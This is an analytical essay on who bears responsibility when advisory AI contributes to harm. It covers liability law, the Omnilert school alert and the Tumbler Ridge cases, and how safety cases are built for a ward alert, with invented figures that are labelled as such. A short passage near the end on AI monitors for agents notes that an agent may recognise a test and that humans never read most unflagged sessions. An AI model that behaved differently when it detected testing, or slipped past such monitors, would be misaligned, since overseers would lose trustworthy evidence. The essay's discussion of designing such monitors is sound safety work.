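The traditional view is that professionals should answer for their decisions. An interviewee in The Hospitalist says that clinicians are "still liable for making a bad decision, even if AI is driving that". This view is reasonable because the patient needs someone to weigh the advice against everything else, and a doctor who could blame the software would have less reason to do so carefully. In *Automation Bias and the Future of Clinical Responsibility*, Lam defends a version of this view in which a physician who overrides the AI for a reason she can explain should be safe from liability, while one who follows it blindly should not.

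Critics reply that the person who makes the final decision may have little control over it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares such people to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology's reputation at the expense of the nearest human operator.

One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the reactor, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. Thinking there was too much water, they shut off pumps that could have replaced what was lost, and part of the core melted. Newspapers blamed human error, but managers had known for weeks about trouble with the pipe whose blockage started the accident and had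 chosen not to shut down the reactor.

Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse. Her concept explains why they drew so much of the blame, but not how much they deserved. If applied carelessly, it could excuse anyone who works with a computer. For example, a doctor is not a crumple zone if she approves a recommendation without reading it when she has an hour, the full chart and the patient in front of her.

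Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) make a similar argument about the law in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*. A clinician may absorb legal liability for recommendations that she had no part in designing and can't fully understand, much as a heat sink absorbs heat from a machine. Lawton, who works on clinical AI at a hospital in Bradford, lists himself as "a potential liability sink" in the paper's declaration of interests. They base their argument on how English law works rather than on a count of court cases, so it identifies a risk but doesn't show how often it happens.

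One proposed remedy is to change what the AI shows. For example, software could predict a patient's blood results under each treatment instead of recommending insulin, and leave the doctor and patient to choose. This gives the doctor a real decision to answer for, although a wrong prediction could still mislead her. The approach would be little use for emergency alerts, when there is no time for discussion.

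Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, took the more radical position that sometimes nobody can fairly be held responsible for what a learning machine does, because its makers may be unable to predict its behaviour. He argued that society must then either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

The gap looks narrower for an advisory AI. A developer may be unable to predict which patients its software will miss, but a silent trial can show roughly how many. Whoever then decides that this number is acceptable can be held responsible for that decision. The argument for a gap is stronger when the software fails in a way that no reasonable test would have revealed. Even for those failures, the hospital and developer can agree in advance who will compensate the patient, without blaming anyone.

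### Why people sue the doctor

To win a negligence claim, a patient generally has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, fell below the standard of a reasonably competent professional, and so caused the harm. Lawton and colleagues explain that in England the doctor is usually the easiest to sue, because the claim needs less evidence than one against a developer. The hospital is also liable for its employee's negligence and can pay. But the claim still succeeds only if the doctor is found to be at fault. A doctor who loses can seek a contribution from the developer, unless the contract rules it out, but must prove that the developer was also liable.

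American researchers have tested how jurors might treat such cases. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave 2,000 adults a story about a doctor whose choice of treatment harmed a patient. The doctor had either accepted or rejected an AI's recommendation, which was for either standard or unusual care. People judged the doctor less harshly for accepting a recommendation of standard care. Rejecting a recommendation of unusual care and giving standard care instead did not protect the doctor in the same way.

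For *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues asked more than 1,300 adults about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. In the brain-bleed version, 56% sided with the patient when there was no AI. That rose to 73% when an AI had detected the bleed and the radiologist had disagreed with the finding. When the AI had also missed the bleed, 50% sided with the patient, which was not clearly different from the result without AI.

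These were individual opinions about short stories, formed without expert witnesses or jury discussion. Most malpractice claims never reach a jury, and in England a judge decides them without one. Still, fear of a lawsuit can affect a doctor's decisions even if no one sues.

Fear of liability is likely to make people accept advice defensively. A radiologist who dismisses a correct flag risks a lawsuit, while a patient who has an unnecessary scan will probably never sue. Suppose software flags 100 images, of which 12 show disease, and a radiologist would normally dismiss 80 of the 88 false flags. If fear of a lawsuit leads her to dismiss only 40, then 40 more healthy patients will have follow-up tests. The hospital's safety case would also be wrong, because it relied on her to reject bad advice.

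Medical Protection, which indemnifies doctors, says in a passage quoted by Marks & Clerk that doctors may face negligence claims if they reject appropriate AI advice, and may become the obvious target for damages if they follow bad advice. According to Medical Economics (2025), researchers at Johns Hopkins and the University of Texas at Austin warn that the strain of risking liability either way could add to burnout and medical errors.

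Bernstein and colleagues also found that when participants learned how often the AI's positive findings were wrong, the share siding with the patient in the brain-bleed version fell from 73% to 49%. The effect was much smaller for lung cancer. A hospital that has measured its false alarms can therefore use the figures to set the threshold, and they might also help it defend staff who were right to be sceptical.

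### Suing the developer

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes it easier to sue the developer. It covers software, including AI, in products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. An injured patient has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the developer was careless. A court can order the developer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the developer refuses. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes either excessively difficult to prove and the patient shows that it is likely.

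Three other features matter for advisory AI:

- A doctor's mistake does not reduce what the developer owes the patient, although the developer may be able to recover a share from the hospital under national law.
- The developer stays responsible for defects caused by its updates, or by its failure to supply a necessary safety update.
- According to the directive's preamble, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. A label telling users to check every output is therefore a poor defence.

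Bad advice is still hard to bring under product law. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader who followed the advice was hurt. The court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product, and the new directive's preamble also says that information is not a product.

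A developer might argue that a recommendation is only information too. That argument seems weak for a sepsis alert, because the software's whole function is to turn a patient's data into a warning. A chatbot that repeats a textbook's mistake is closer to the newspaper. Courts have not yet decided which recommendations count as only information under the new rules.

Products already on the market stay under the old rules, so a hospital may have software under both sets of rules for years. England has not adopted the change. According to Lawton and colleagues, software supplied without hardware does not appear to be a product under England's 1987 Act. The EU's AI Act sets safety duties for developers but doesn't settle who compensates an injured patient.

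### When the score is the decision

A company that supplies a score can't always avoid responsibility by leaving the decision to someone else. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sold lenders scores that estimated how likely people were to repay their debts. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA to explain her score. The agency told her the score and outlined its method, but refused to reveal the individual factors and their weights, which it called a trade secret. It also argued that the lender made the decision.

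EU data protection law generally bars decisions made solely by automated means if they seriously affect someone, unless the person consents or another exception applies. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score is itself such a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal almost every time. The Court of Justice reasoned that people would lose protection if only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, because the lender could not explain a score it hadn't calculated.

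The case concerned credit and data rights, not compensation for injury, and an alert that brings a nurse to the bedside is quite different from a refused loan. The ruling is a closer fit for software that ranks patients for a scarce treatment when staff almost always follow the ranking. The rate at which staff accept the software's output is then both legal and safety evidence. A developer that advertises 98% acceptance may help show that its software makes the decisions.

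### A cancelled alert in Baltimore County

On the evening of 20 October 2025, police drew their guns on Taki Allen, a student at Kenwood High School in Maryland, who had been holding a bag of Doritos. The school's cameras feed Omnilert, AI software that looks for guns. Many people remember the case as one in which software mistook a snack for a weapon and nobody checked, but somebody did check. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the timeline:

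| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| **7:04 pm** | Omnilert issued an alert. |
| **7:05–7:06** | Two school safety officials and a police department official reviewed it and cancelled it. |
| **7:17** | The principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct. |
| **7:23** | The first officer arrived, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. |

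The alert had gone to 15 people, ten of them from the police department, according to an inspector general's findings reported by The Banner. The principal opened it from a text message and enlarged the video to look at the student's hand. The investigators noted that someone doing this on a phone could easily miss the text cancelling the alert. The principal noticed the cancellation only after the police had cleared the school grounds.

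Principals are supposed to work directly with the central safety office. This principal reported trying to contact safety staff, but turned to the school's police officer without knowing that safety staff had cancelled the alert. The school system had chosen to send principals unreviewed alerts "for awareness", although fewer than 1% of its thousands of alerts had needed the police. It told investigators that it had trained its principals, but it had no attendance logs to prove it. The developer could have designed the software so that a cancellation replaced the original message on every phone.

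The school system responded mainly with reminders and retraining. The inspector general also recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts and having everyone use the app instead of text messages. Those changes seem more promising because they make the mistake harder to repeat, even if a principal forgets the training.

The company blamed the alert on the lighting on the bag and other image problems, while the inspector general concluded that the position and angle of Allen's hand had triggered it. Allen's grandfather believes that racial bias played a part. The inspector general found no bias, because the software doesn't consider race. But software can make more errors for one group without using race as an input, so investigators would need to compare false-alarm rates between groups to rule out bias in the software. That comparison still wouldn't show whether the principal would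 have called the police about white students, which the grandfather also questions.

### The account OpenAI flagged

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, 18, killed two family members at home and six people at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, before killing herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account about eight months earlier. In a letter to a Canadian minister, O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote that automated software had detected the account and human reviewers had then examined it. OpenAI did not tell the police because it saw no "credible and imminent planning", which its rules required for a referral. She later opened a second account, which OpenAI's system for catching repeat offenders missed. The company discovered it only after her name became public.

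The case therefore involved two different failures. The software correctly warned about the first account, and people responded by closing it, but they didn't pass the warning on to anyone who could protect the public. There was no warning about the second account.

British Columbia alleges that the review team recommended telling the police and that OpenAI's leaders refused, as Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*. Nobody has proved this in court. If this is true, the reviewers had the information but lacked the authority to act on it, and the leaders should answer for the decision. The province also says that one phone call could have prevented the attack. That is harder to establish because it depends on what the police could lawfully have done and whether their action would still have had an effect eight months later.

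OpenAI first argued that the lawsuits belong in Canada. In December, it asked the court to dismiss them, saying it had no duty to warn the police. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), the company argues that its position differs from that of a psychotherapist whose patient seriously threatens an identifiable person. It also says that ChatGPT refused the user's requests over 1,800 times and suggested over 500 times that she seek professional help. Those figures are relevant to how the chatbot behaved, but not to whether staff who had read the flagged conversations should have told someone.

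The comparison with a therapist is partly convincing, but a therapist knows the patient and hears a few dozen people a week, while OpenAI screens hundreds of millions of users. Suppose its reviewers see 10,000 accounts with violent material in a year, and five belong to people who will attack someone. Suppose also that a strict rule refers 50 accounts to the police, including two of the five. Referring every account would include all five but add 9,947 false referrals, or more than 3,300 for each extra attacker. Even one false referral can cause harm, as the false report of a weapon at Kenwood did.

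But scale is a reason to choose the threshold carefully, and it doesn't justify having no duty. OpenAI has since relaxed its criteria, because people may not mention a target, a method and a time to a chatbot even when there is a risk of imminent violence. It says it would refer the same account today. The tragedy showed that a dangerous person could easily fail to meet the old requirement, though one case can't prove that the threshold was wrong.

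Canadian law gave the company little guidance. CIPPIC, a Canadian law clinic, describes a gap in the rules on what AI companies must do when they detect alarming behaviour. A bill introduced in June 2026 would require chatbot companies to act responsibly and have crisis protocols for cases involving violence, according to paNOW's *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026). A company writing a safety case can state who decides on a referral, by what criteria, and how quickly, without waiting for the law.

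### Duties that people can meet

A safety case that relies on someone to catch an error gives that person a duty, whether or not it names them. It should therefore show that they have the means to carry it out. Here is an example for a hospital alert:

| Duty | Who holds it | Time | Information | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Answer alerts** | A named nurse on each shift | A limit on alerts from all systems | The readings behind each alert, with times | May call the response team without a doctor's agreement |
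| **Find misses** | The ward's safety lead | Paid hours for reviewing records | A random sample of patients without alerts | May reopen the safety case |
| **Set the threshold and staffing** | A named executive | A monthly review | Response rates, including the worst shifts | May add staff or suspend the alert |
| **Correct the software** | The developer | A deadline for each level of severity | Errors and outages reported by hospitals | May withdraw a faulty version |

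The hospital should calculate whether staff have time to carry out these duties. If a nurse gets 40 alerts in a 12-hour shift and each takes 12 minutes to answer, the alerts alone take eight hours. A policy that requires her to answer each one within ten minutes while caring for her other patients doesn't make anyone safer, and it ensures that she will have broken a rule when something goes wrong. The executive who approved the policy should either change it or take responsibility for the alerts she can't get to.

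If a person lacks the time, information or authority for a duty, the hospital has to supply what is missing or give the duty to someone who has all three. Otherwise it must remove the duty from the safety case, along with any claim that depends on it. At Kenwood, the reviewers had the authority to cancel an alert but no way to stop the people who had already received it.

A hospital should refuse contract terms that prevent it or its staff from recovering a share of compensation from the developer when the software was at fault. It should also require the developer to report errors found at other hospitals, since staff on a single ward cannot see them.

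After an incident, investigators need to know what the person saw at the time. The software should keep a copy of each screen or message, the version that produced it, and the other alerts the person received that shift. Without that record, an investigator may stop after finding that a nurse dismissed a correct warning.

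## What does a complete safety argument look like?

A complete safety argument for an advisory AI covers every step from the software's score to what happens to the people at risk. Published methods cover the software best, so a hospital that follows them still has to add most of the argument about its own staff.

### Methods from York and the NHS

AMLAS is a University of York method for building a safety case for a machine-learning component. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divide the work into six stages:

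1. **Scope:** decide which of the whole system's safety requirements the component has to meet.
2. **Requirements:** turn these into targets for the model, such as a true-positive rate.
3. **Data:** show that the training and test data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced.
4. **Learning:** build the model and test it during development.
5. **Verification:** test it on data that played no part in its training.
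6. **Deployment:** integrate it into the wider system and test it there.

Each stage produces part of the written argument, and a failure at one stage can send developers back to an earlier one. But the method takes the system's safety requirements as given. Hawkins and colleagues tell developers to consider automation bias when they rely on a person to catch errors, but measuring it belongs in the wider safety case. So a hospital could have a perfect AMLAS case for a ward alert without knowing whether nurses respond to it.

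Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues add in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (2025) that the method is mainly for traditional machine learning. A tool built on a language model, like AI Consult in Kenya, would need further argument.

An NHS supplement, *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning*, warns that a model can perform well overall and still be unsafe. For example, it can fail to recognise a rare condition because it was trained on too few examples. The supplement also tells manufacturers and hospitals to agree on who will monitor the model. A manufacturer that says it can monitor the model without the hospital should provide clear evidence.

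England has two clinical safety standards for health software, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for the organisations that use it. *My submission to the national review of clinical risk management standards* (Flashman, 2026) says they require a named clinical safety officer, a hazard log, a safety case and a documented decision about how much remaining risk to accept. Having separate standards for manufacturers and users suits advisory AI, because only the hospital can provide evidence about its own nurses.

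The current versions of DCB0129 and DCB0160 date from 2018. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that health bodies must "have regard to" them, which is weaker than a duty to comply. Recent changes in the law allow future versions to require compliance, including from software suppliers. NHS England's focus groups identified AI governance as a gap and wanted stronger monitoring after launch. A public consultation on revising the standards closed on 11 September 2026. According to the Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026), the UK government accepted all 44 recommendations of a national commission on AI in healthcare in October, including continuous monitoring of AI medical devices in real use.

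In York's BIG argument (for "balanced, integrated and grounded"), Habli and colleagues link four arguments, which cover ethics, the whole system, specific-purpose models and general-purpose models. AMLAS supplies the argument for specific-purpose models. The ethical argument has to show that benefits and risks are distributed fairly. This matters for a ward alert because patients who never deteriorate bear much of the burden of false alarms.

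One example is a satellite system that warns of wildfires. It has to locate a fire to within 200 metres, report it within three hours of its start, and identify 95% of the fires that its instrument captures. It must also raise no more false alerts than an existing service, which averages 52 a month. These requirements are clear, but the 95% target excludes fires that the instrument never captures, and none of the requirements covers what fire crews do with an alert.

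### The AI Clinician

The AI Clinician recommends doses of two treatments for sepsis: intravenous fluids, and vasopressors, which raise blood pressure. Its developers used reinforcement learning, in which software learns which actions tend to lead to good results, and trained it on intensive-care records. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, applied the principles of AMLAS to it. (AMLAS focuses on other kinds of machine learning, but Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, have since extended it to this one.)

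Using expert opinion and earlier research, Festor and colleagues defined four hazardous decisions and counted how often clinicians had made them:

| Hazardous decision | Times the situation arose | Times clinicians made the decision |
|---|---|---|
| **No vasopressor and little or no fluid, despite low blood pressure** | 29,089 | 15,630 (54%) |
| **The maximum vasopressor dose, despite high blood pressure** | 118,869 | 2,986 (3%) |
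| **No fluid, despite low blood pressure and signs of too little fluid** | 661 | 356 (54%) |
| **The maximum fluid dose, despite normal blood pressure and signs of too much fluid** | 9,409 | 3,517 (37%) |

Overall, they report that clinicians made one of these decisions at 21,489 of 984,269 points in the records. (The counts in the table sum to 1,000 more. Overlap between the two scenarios with low blood pressure can explain at most 356 of the difference.) At the same points, the original model recommended one of these decisions 20,079 times. After the researchers retrained it with a penalty for these decisions, the number fell to 18,929, 12% below the clinicians' total.

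This supports the narrow claim that, in these records, the retrained model recommended the four decisions less often than clinicians made them. It doesn't show that patients would do better, because the researchers did not compare the outcomes of safe and unsafe decisions. Some of the clinicians' "unsafe" decisions were probably deliberate. For example, some patients with bleeding around the brain need unusually high blood pressure. The researchers also counted the retrained model's decisions on its training data, so the improvement could be smaller for new patients.

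A safety case also depends on which hazards it covers, because a model can be safer than clinicians on all of them and more dangerous on one that nobody listed. Habli and colleagues describe a similar sepsis model that recommended a sudden large change in vasopressor dose in 35% of cases, compared with 3% for clinicians. Retraining cut this to 8%, still more than double the clinicians' rate.

The study tested the AI Clinician's recommendations but not what clinicians do with them. Suppose the retrained model and the clinicians both chose an unsafe dose at the same 9,000 points. The model would then offer a safe alternative to 12,489 of the clinicians' unsafe decisions, but would recommend an unsafe dose at 9,929 points where the clinician had chosen safely. If clinicians accepted 30% of those safe suggestions and 50% of the unsafe ones, they would avoid about 3,750 unsafe decisions and make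 about 4,960 new ones. The hospital would have more unsafe decisions than before, even though the model makes fewer than the clinicians. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians still need to assess the tool at the bedside.

### A safety case for an invented ward alert

The hospital, alert and figures in this example are invented. The alert covers adult wards and sends the nurse a message when a patient's risk score passes a threshold. The message shows the readings used to calculate the score and suggests a likely cause, such as infection or bleeding.

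The top claim is that patients are no worse off on any shift than under current care, and that the hospital can expect to help more deteriorating patients in time. A comparison makes sense because patients deteriorate with or without the alert, and no system will catch them all. Hawkins and colleagues list comparison with an existing system as one way to decide how much risk is acceptable. However, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that nobody may ever have certified the existing system. Matching current care means little if the ward is badly run, so the hospital should first check that current care meets its own standards.

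| Sub-claim | Evidence | Acceptance figure | Strongest doubt | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Detection:** the software warns about most deteriorating patients before staff have acted | Silent trial on the same wards | At least 70%, at the low end of the 95% interval | Nobody recorded some of the misses | Clinicians review a random sample of patients without alerts |
| **Threshold:** the cut-off reflects the agreed cost of a miss | Hits and false alarms at several cut-offs | Lowest total cost, whether a miss is as bad as 20 false alarms or 50 | Staff may ignore more alerts at this cut-off than at a higher one | Try two cut-offs on live wards |
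| **Alert load:** nurses have time to answer | Logs from all alert systems | At most 12 alerts per nurse on 95% of shifts | Nurses may tire after eight | Compare responses on light and heavy shifts |
| **Response:** correct alerts bring help in time | Timed visits to the bedside | Help within 15 minutes for 85% of correct alerts, both by day and at night | Staff try harder during a trial | Measure again after six and 12 months |
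| **Wrong advice:** staff catch wrong causes | Practice cases, some with a wrong cause | Staff accept at most 20% of wrong causes and at least 80% of right ones | Staff may check less on a busy shift | On real cases, staff record their own view before seeing the suggested cause |
| **Silence:** staff still watch patients without alerts | Comparison of live and silent wards | 95% of routine checks on time, and a fall of at most five points in the share of missed patients whom staff notice | Too few missed patients to detect a small fall | Combine results from several hospitals |
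| **Duties:** someone can act on every alert | Rotas and drills | No shift without a named nurse who may call the response team directly | Nurses may be afraid to use that authority | Count direct calls, and ask nurses who waited why they did |
| **Monitoring:** the hospital would notice a decline | Rehearsal with a fault added to a copy of the data | Staff detect a fall in sensitivity from 75% to 60% within three months | Successful treatment hides real events | Keep the alert hidden on some wards during the rollout |

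The hospital has to set these figures before it sees the results, and check that meeting them would be enough to support the top claim. Suppose that staff currently help 620 of every 1,000 deteriorating patients in time. If the new system only just meets its figures, the software warns about 700 patients and staff help 595 of them (85%) in time. Staff also help 120 of the 300 patients the software misses, or 40%, compared with 45% of such patients now. The total is 715, which is 95 more than under current care. If the required response rate had been 70%, the total would have been 610, and the hospital could have passed every test while helping fewer patients than it does now.

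Helping patients in time doesn't always save them, so the hospital also has to compare deaths during a staged rollout. If 2% of patients die, a trial with 10,000 patients per group has a good chance of ruling out a rise in deaths of about a quarter. Ruling out a rise of a tenth would take about 60,000 per group. After a year, a single hospital may therefore have good evidence that more patients get help in time but only weak evidence about deaths, and it should say so in its safety case. "No worse off" also applies to patients who never deteriorate, so the hospital should track unnecessary treatment and care that nurses delayed to answer alerts.

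The sub-claim about silence is the hardest to support. With 250 missed patients in each group, the difference in the share that staff notice is uncertain by about nine percentage points either way, so the hospital could easily overlook a five-point fall. Routine checks provide far more data, but a nurse can take a blood pressure on time and still worry less about a low reading because no alert came.

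### If response falls at night

Suppose the software warns staff about 75% of deteriorating patients in the rollout. Staff help 90% of these patients in time during the day, but only 50% at night, when half as many nurses are on duty.

| | Day | Night | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Deteriorating patients** | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| **Helped in time under current care** | 420 | 200 | 620 |
| **With a warning** | 450 | 300 | 750 |
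| **With a warning, and helped in time** | 405 | 150 | 555 |
| **Without a warning, but helped in time** | 75 | 30 | 105 |
| **Helped in time with the alert** | 480 | 180 | 660 |

Over 24 hours, staff help 40 more patients than before. At night they help 20 fewer, because false alarms interrupt their rounds and they check less often on patients without alerts. The night difference could be due to chance, but the hospital has to show that night patients are no worse off, and these results don't show that.

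The model is as accurate at night as by day, so retraining it wouldn't help. Low staffing could also undermine the sub-claims about load, response and silence all at once, so they don't count as independent safeguards in the safety case.

The hospital can use the alert only during the day, or pay for a night responder and measure again. It could also try a higher threshold at night, but it would then need new evidence on detection and silence. It shouldn't lower the response figure to match the results. It also shouldn't use the 24-hour average to defend the alert, because better care during the day doesn't help patients who deteriorate at night.

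### When to withdraw the alert

The safety case should state in advance what would make the hospital switch the alert off. For this alert, the hospital suspends it on the affected wards or shifts if any of these happens:

- Staff help fewer than 80% of patients with correct alerts in time by day, or 65% at night, for two months in a row.
- Deaths on wards with the alert cross a limit that independent statisticians set before launch.
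- The supplier changes the model, or the hospital changes the data it receives, without a new silent test.
- Nobody has carried out the monitoring for two months.

The response limits differ because current care is better by day than at night. If staff notice as many patients without alerts as in the table, they have to help about 77% of those with warnings by day to match current care, but only 57% at night. The limits are set a little above these figures so that the hospital can act before patients are worse off. The rule about model changes matters because suppliers may update a model without notice, as Lee and colleagues note.

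The hospital should withdraw the alert permanently if it can't show a benefit after a year, even if there are no signs of harm, because answering alerts takes time from other patients. Withdrawing the alert also carries a risk, because nurses may have come to rely on it. The hospital should tell every shift that the alert is off, remove it from their screens and add extra checks for the first few weeks.

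### Public warnings and AI monitors

For a public warning, the detection claim has to cover severity and timing. The claim about wrong advice should be based on evidence that taking cover unnecessarily does little harm. Alert load matters less because urgent warnings are rare. The agency has no bedside visits to time, so it needs surveys or other evidence of what people did in response. The claim about duties has to specify who may send the warning and how quickly.

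An AI monitor should instead be compared with the same agents, with the same permissions, running without the monitor. If the company gives agents more freedom because it has a monitor, the safety case has to include the added risk. The detection claim needs evidence from both planted and real cases, since an agent may recognise a test. The response claim has to compare the time reviewers take with the time an agent needs to do harm. The claim about silence is much harder to support, because humans never read most unflagged sessions.

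### Do safety cases invite confirmation bias?

People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. Leveson, who wrote *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), is probably the best-known critic of safety cases. In the mailing-list discussion *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, she argues that reviewers share the writers' confirmation bias, and that without a way to combat it, rules based on past experience would work better. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, cites research suggesting that it is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to produce a safety case free of this bias.

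Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who defend safety cases, consider confirmation bias a credible concern but reject the idea that engineers only write safety cases after they have finished the system. Leveson also wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson disputes this in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*. Comparing industries is weak evidence anyway, because drilling for oil at sea is dangerous under any regulations.

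Hawkins (2025) gives a more practical reply in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, which builds challenges into the writing of the case. After adding each level of the argument, the writers look for evidence that a claim is false or that its support doesn't establish it. For the ward alert, records of nurses arriving late would contradict the response claim. If the "response times" turned out to measure clicks on a phone, the claim would be unsupported, though it might still be true. An independent reviewer then examines the whole case. The method is sensible, but Hawkins illustrates it with a simple infusion pump and doesn't test whether it leads to safer systems.

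Leveson prefers fixed rules, but these are harder to write for advisory AI because there is little past experience to base them on. Regulators could still require certain evidence for every ward alert now, such as a silent trial and separate results for nights. Rules like these would stop a hospital from leaving out the evidence most likely to reflect badly on it.

If the same team fills in every column of the table for the invented alert, the table has the weakness that Leveson describes. A developer asked for the strongest doubt may choose one it can already answer. The hospital should have someone who doesn't benefit from the launch fill in that column, such as a night nurse or a safety officer from another hospital, and let that person delay the launch until the doubt is answered.
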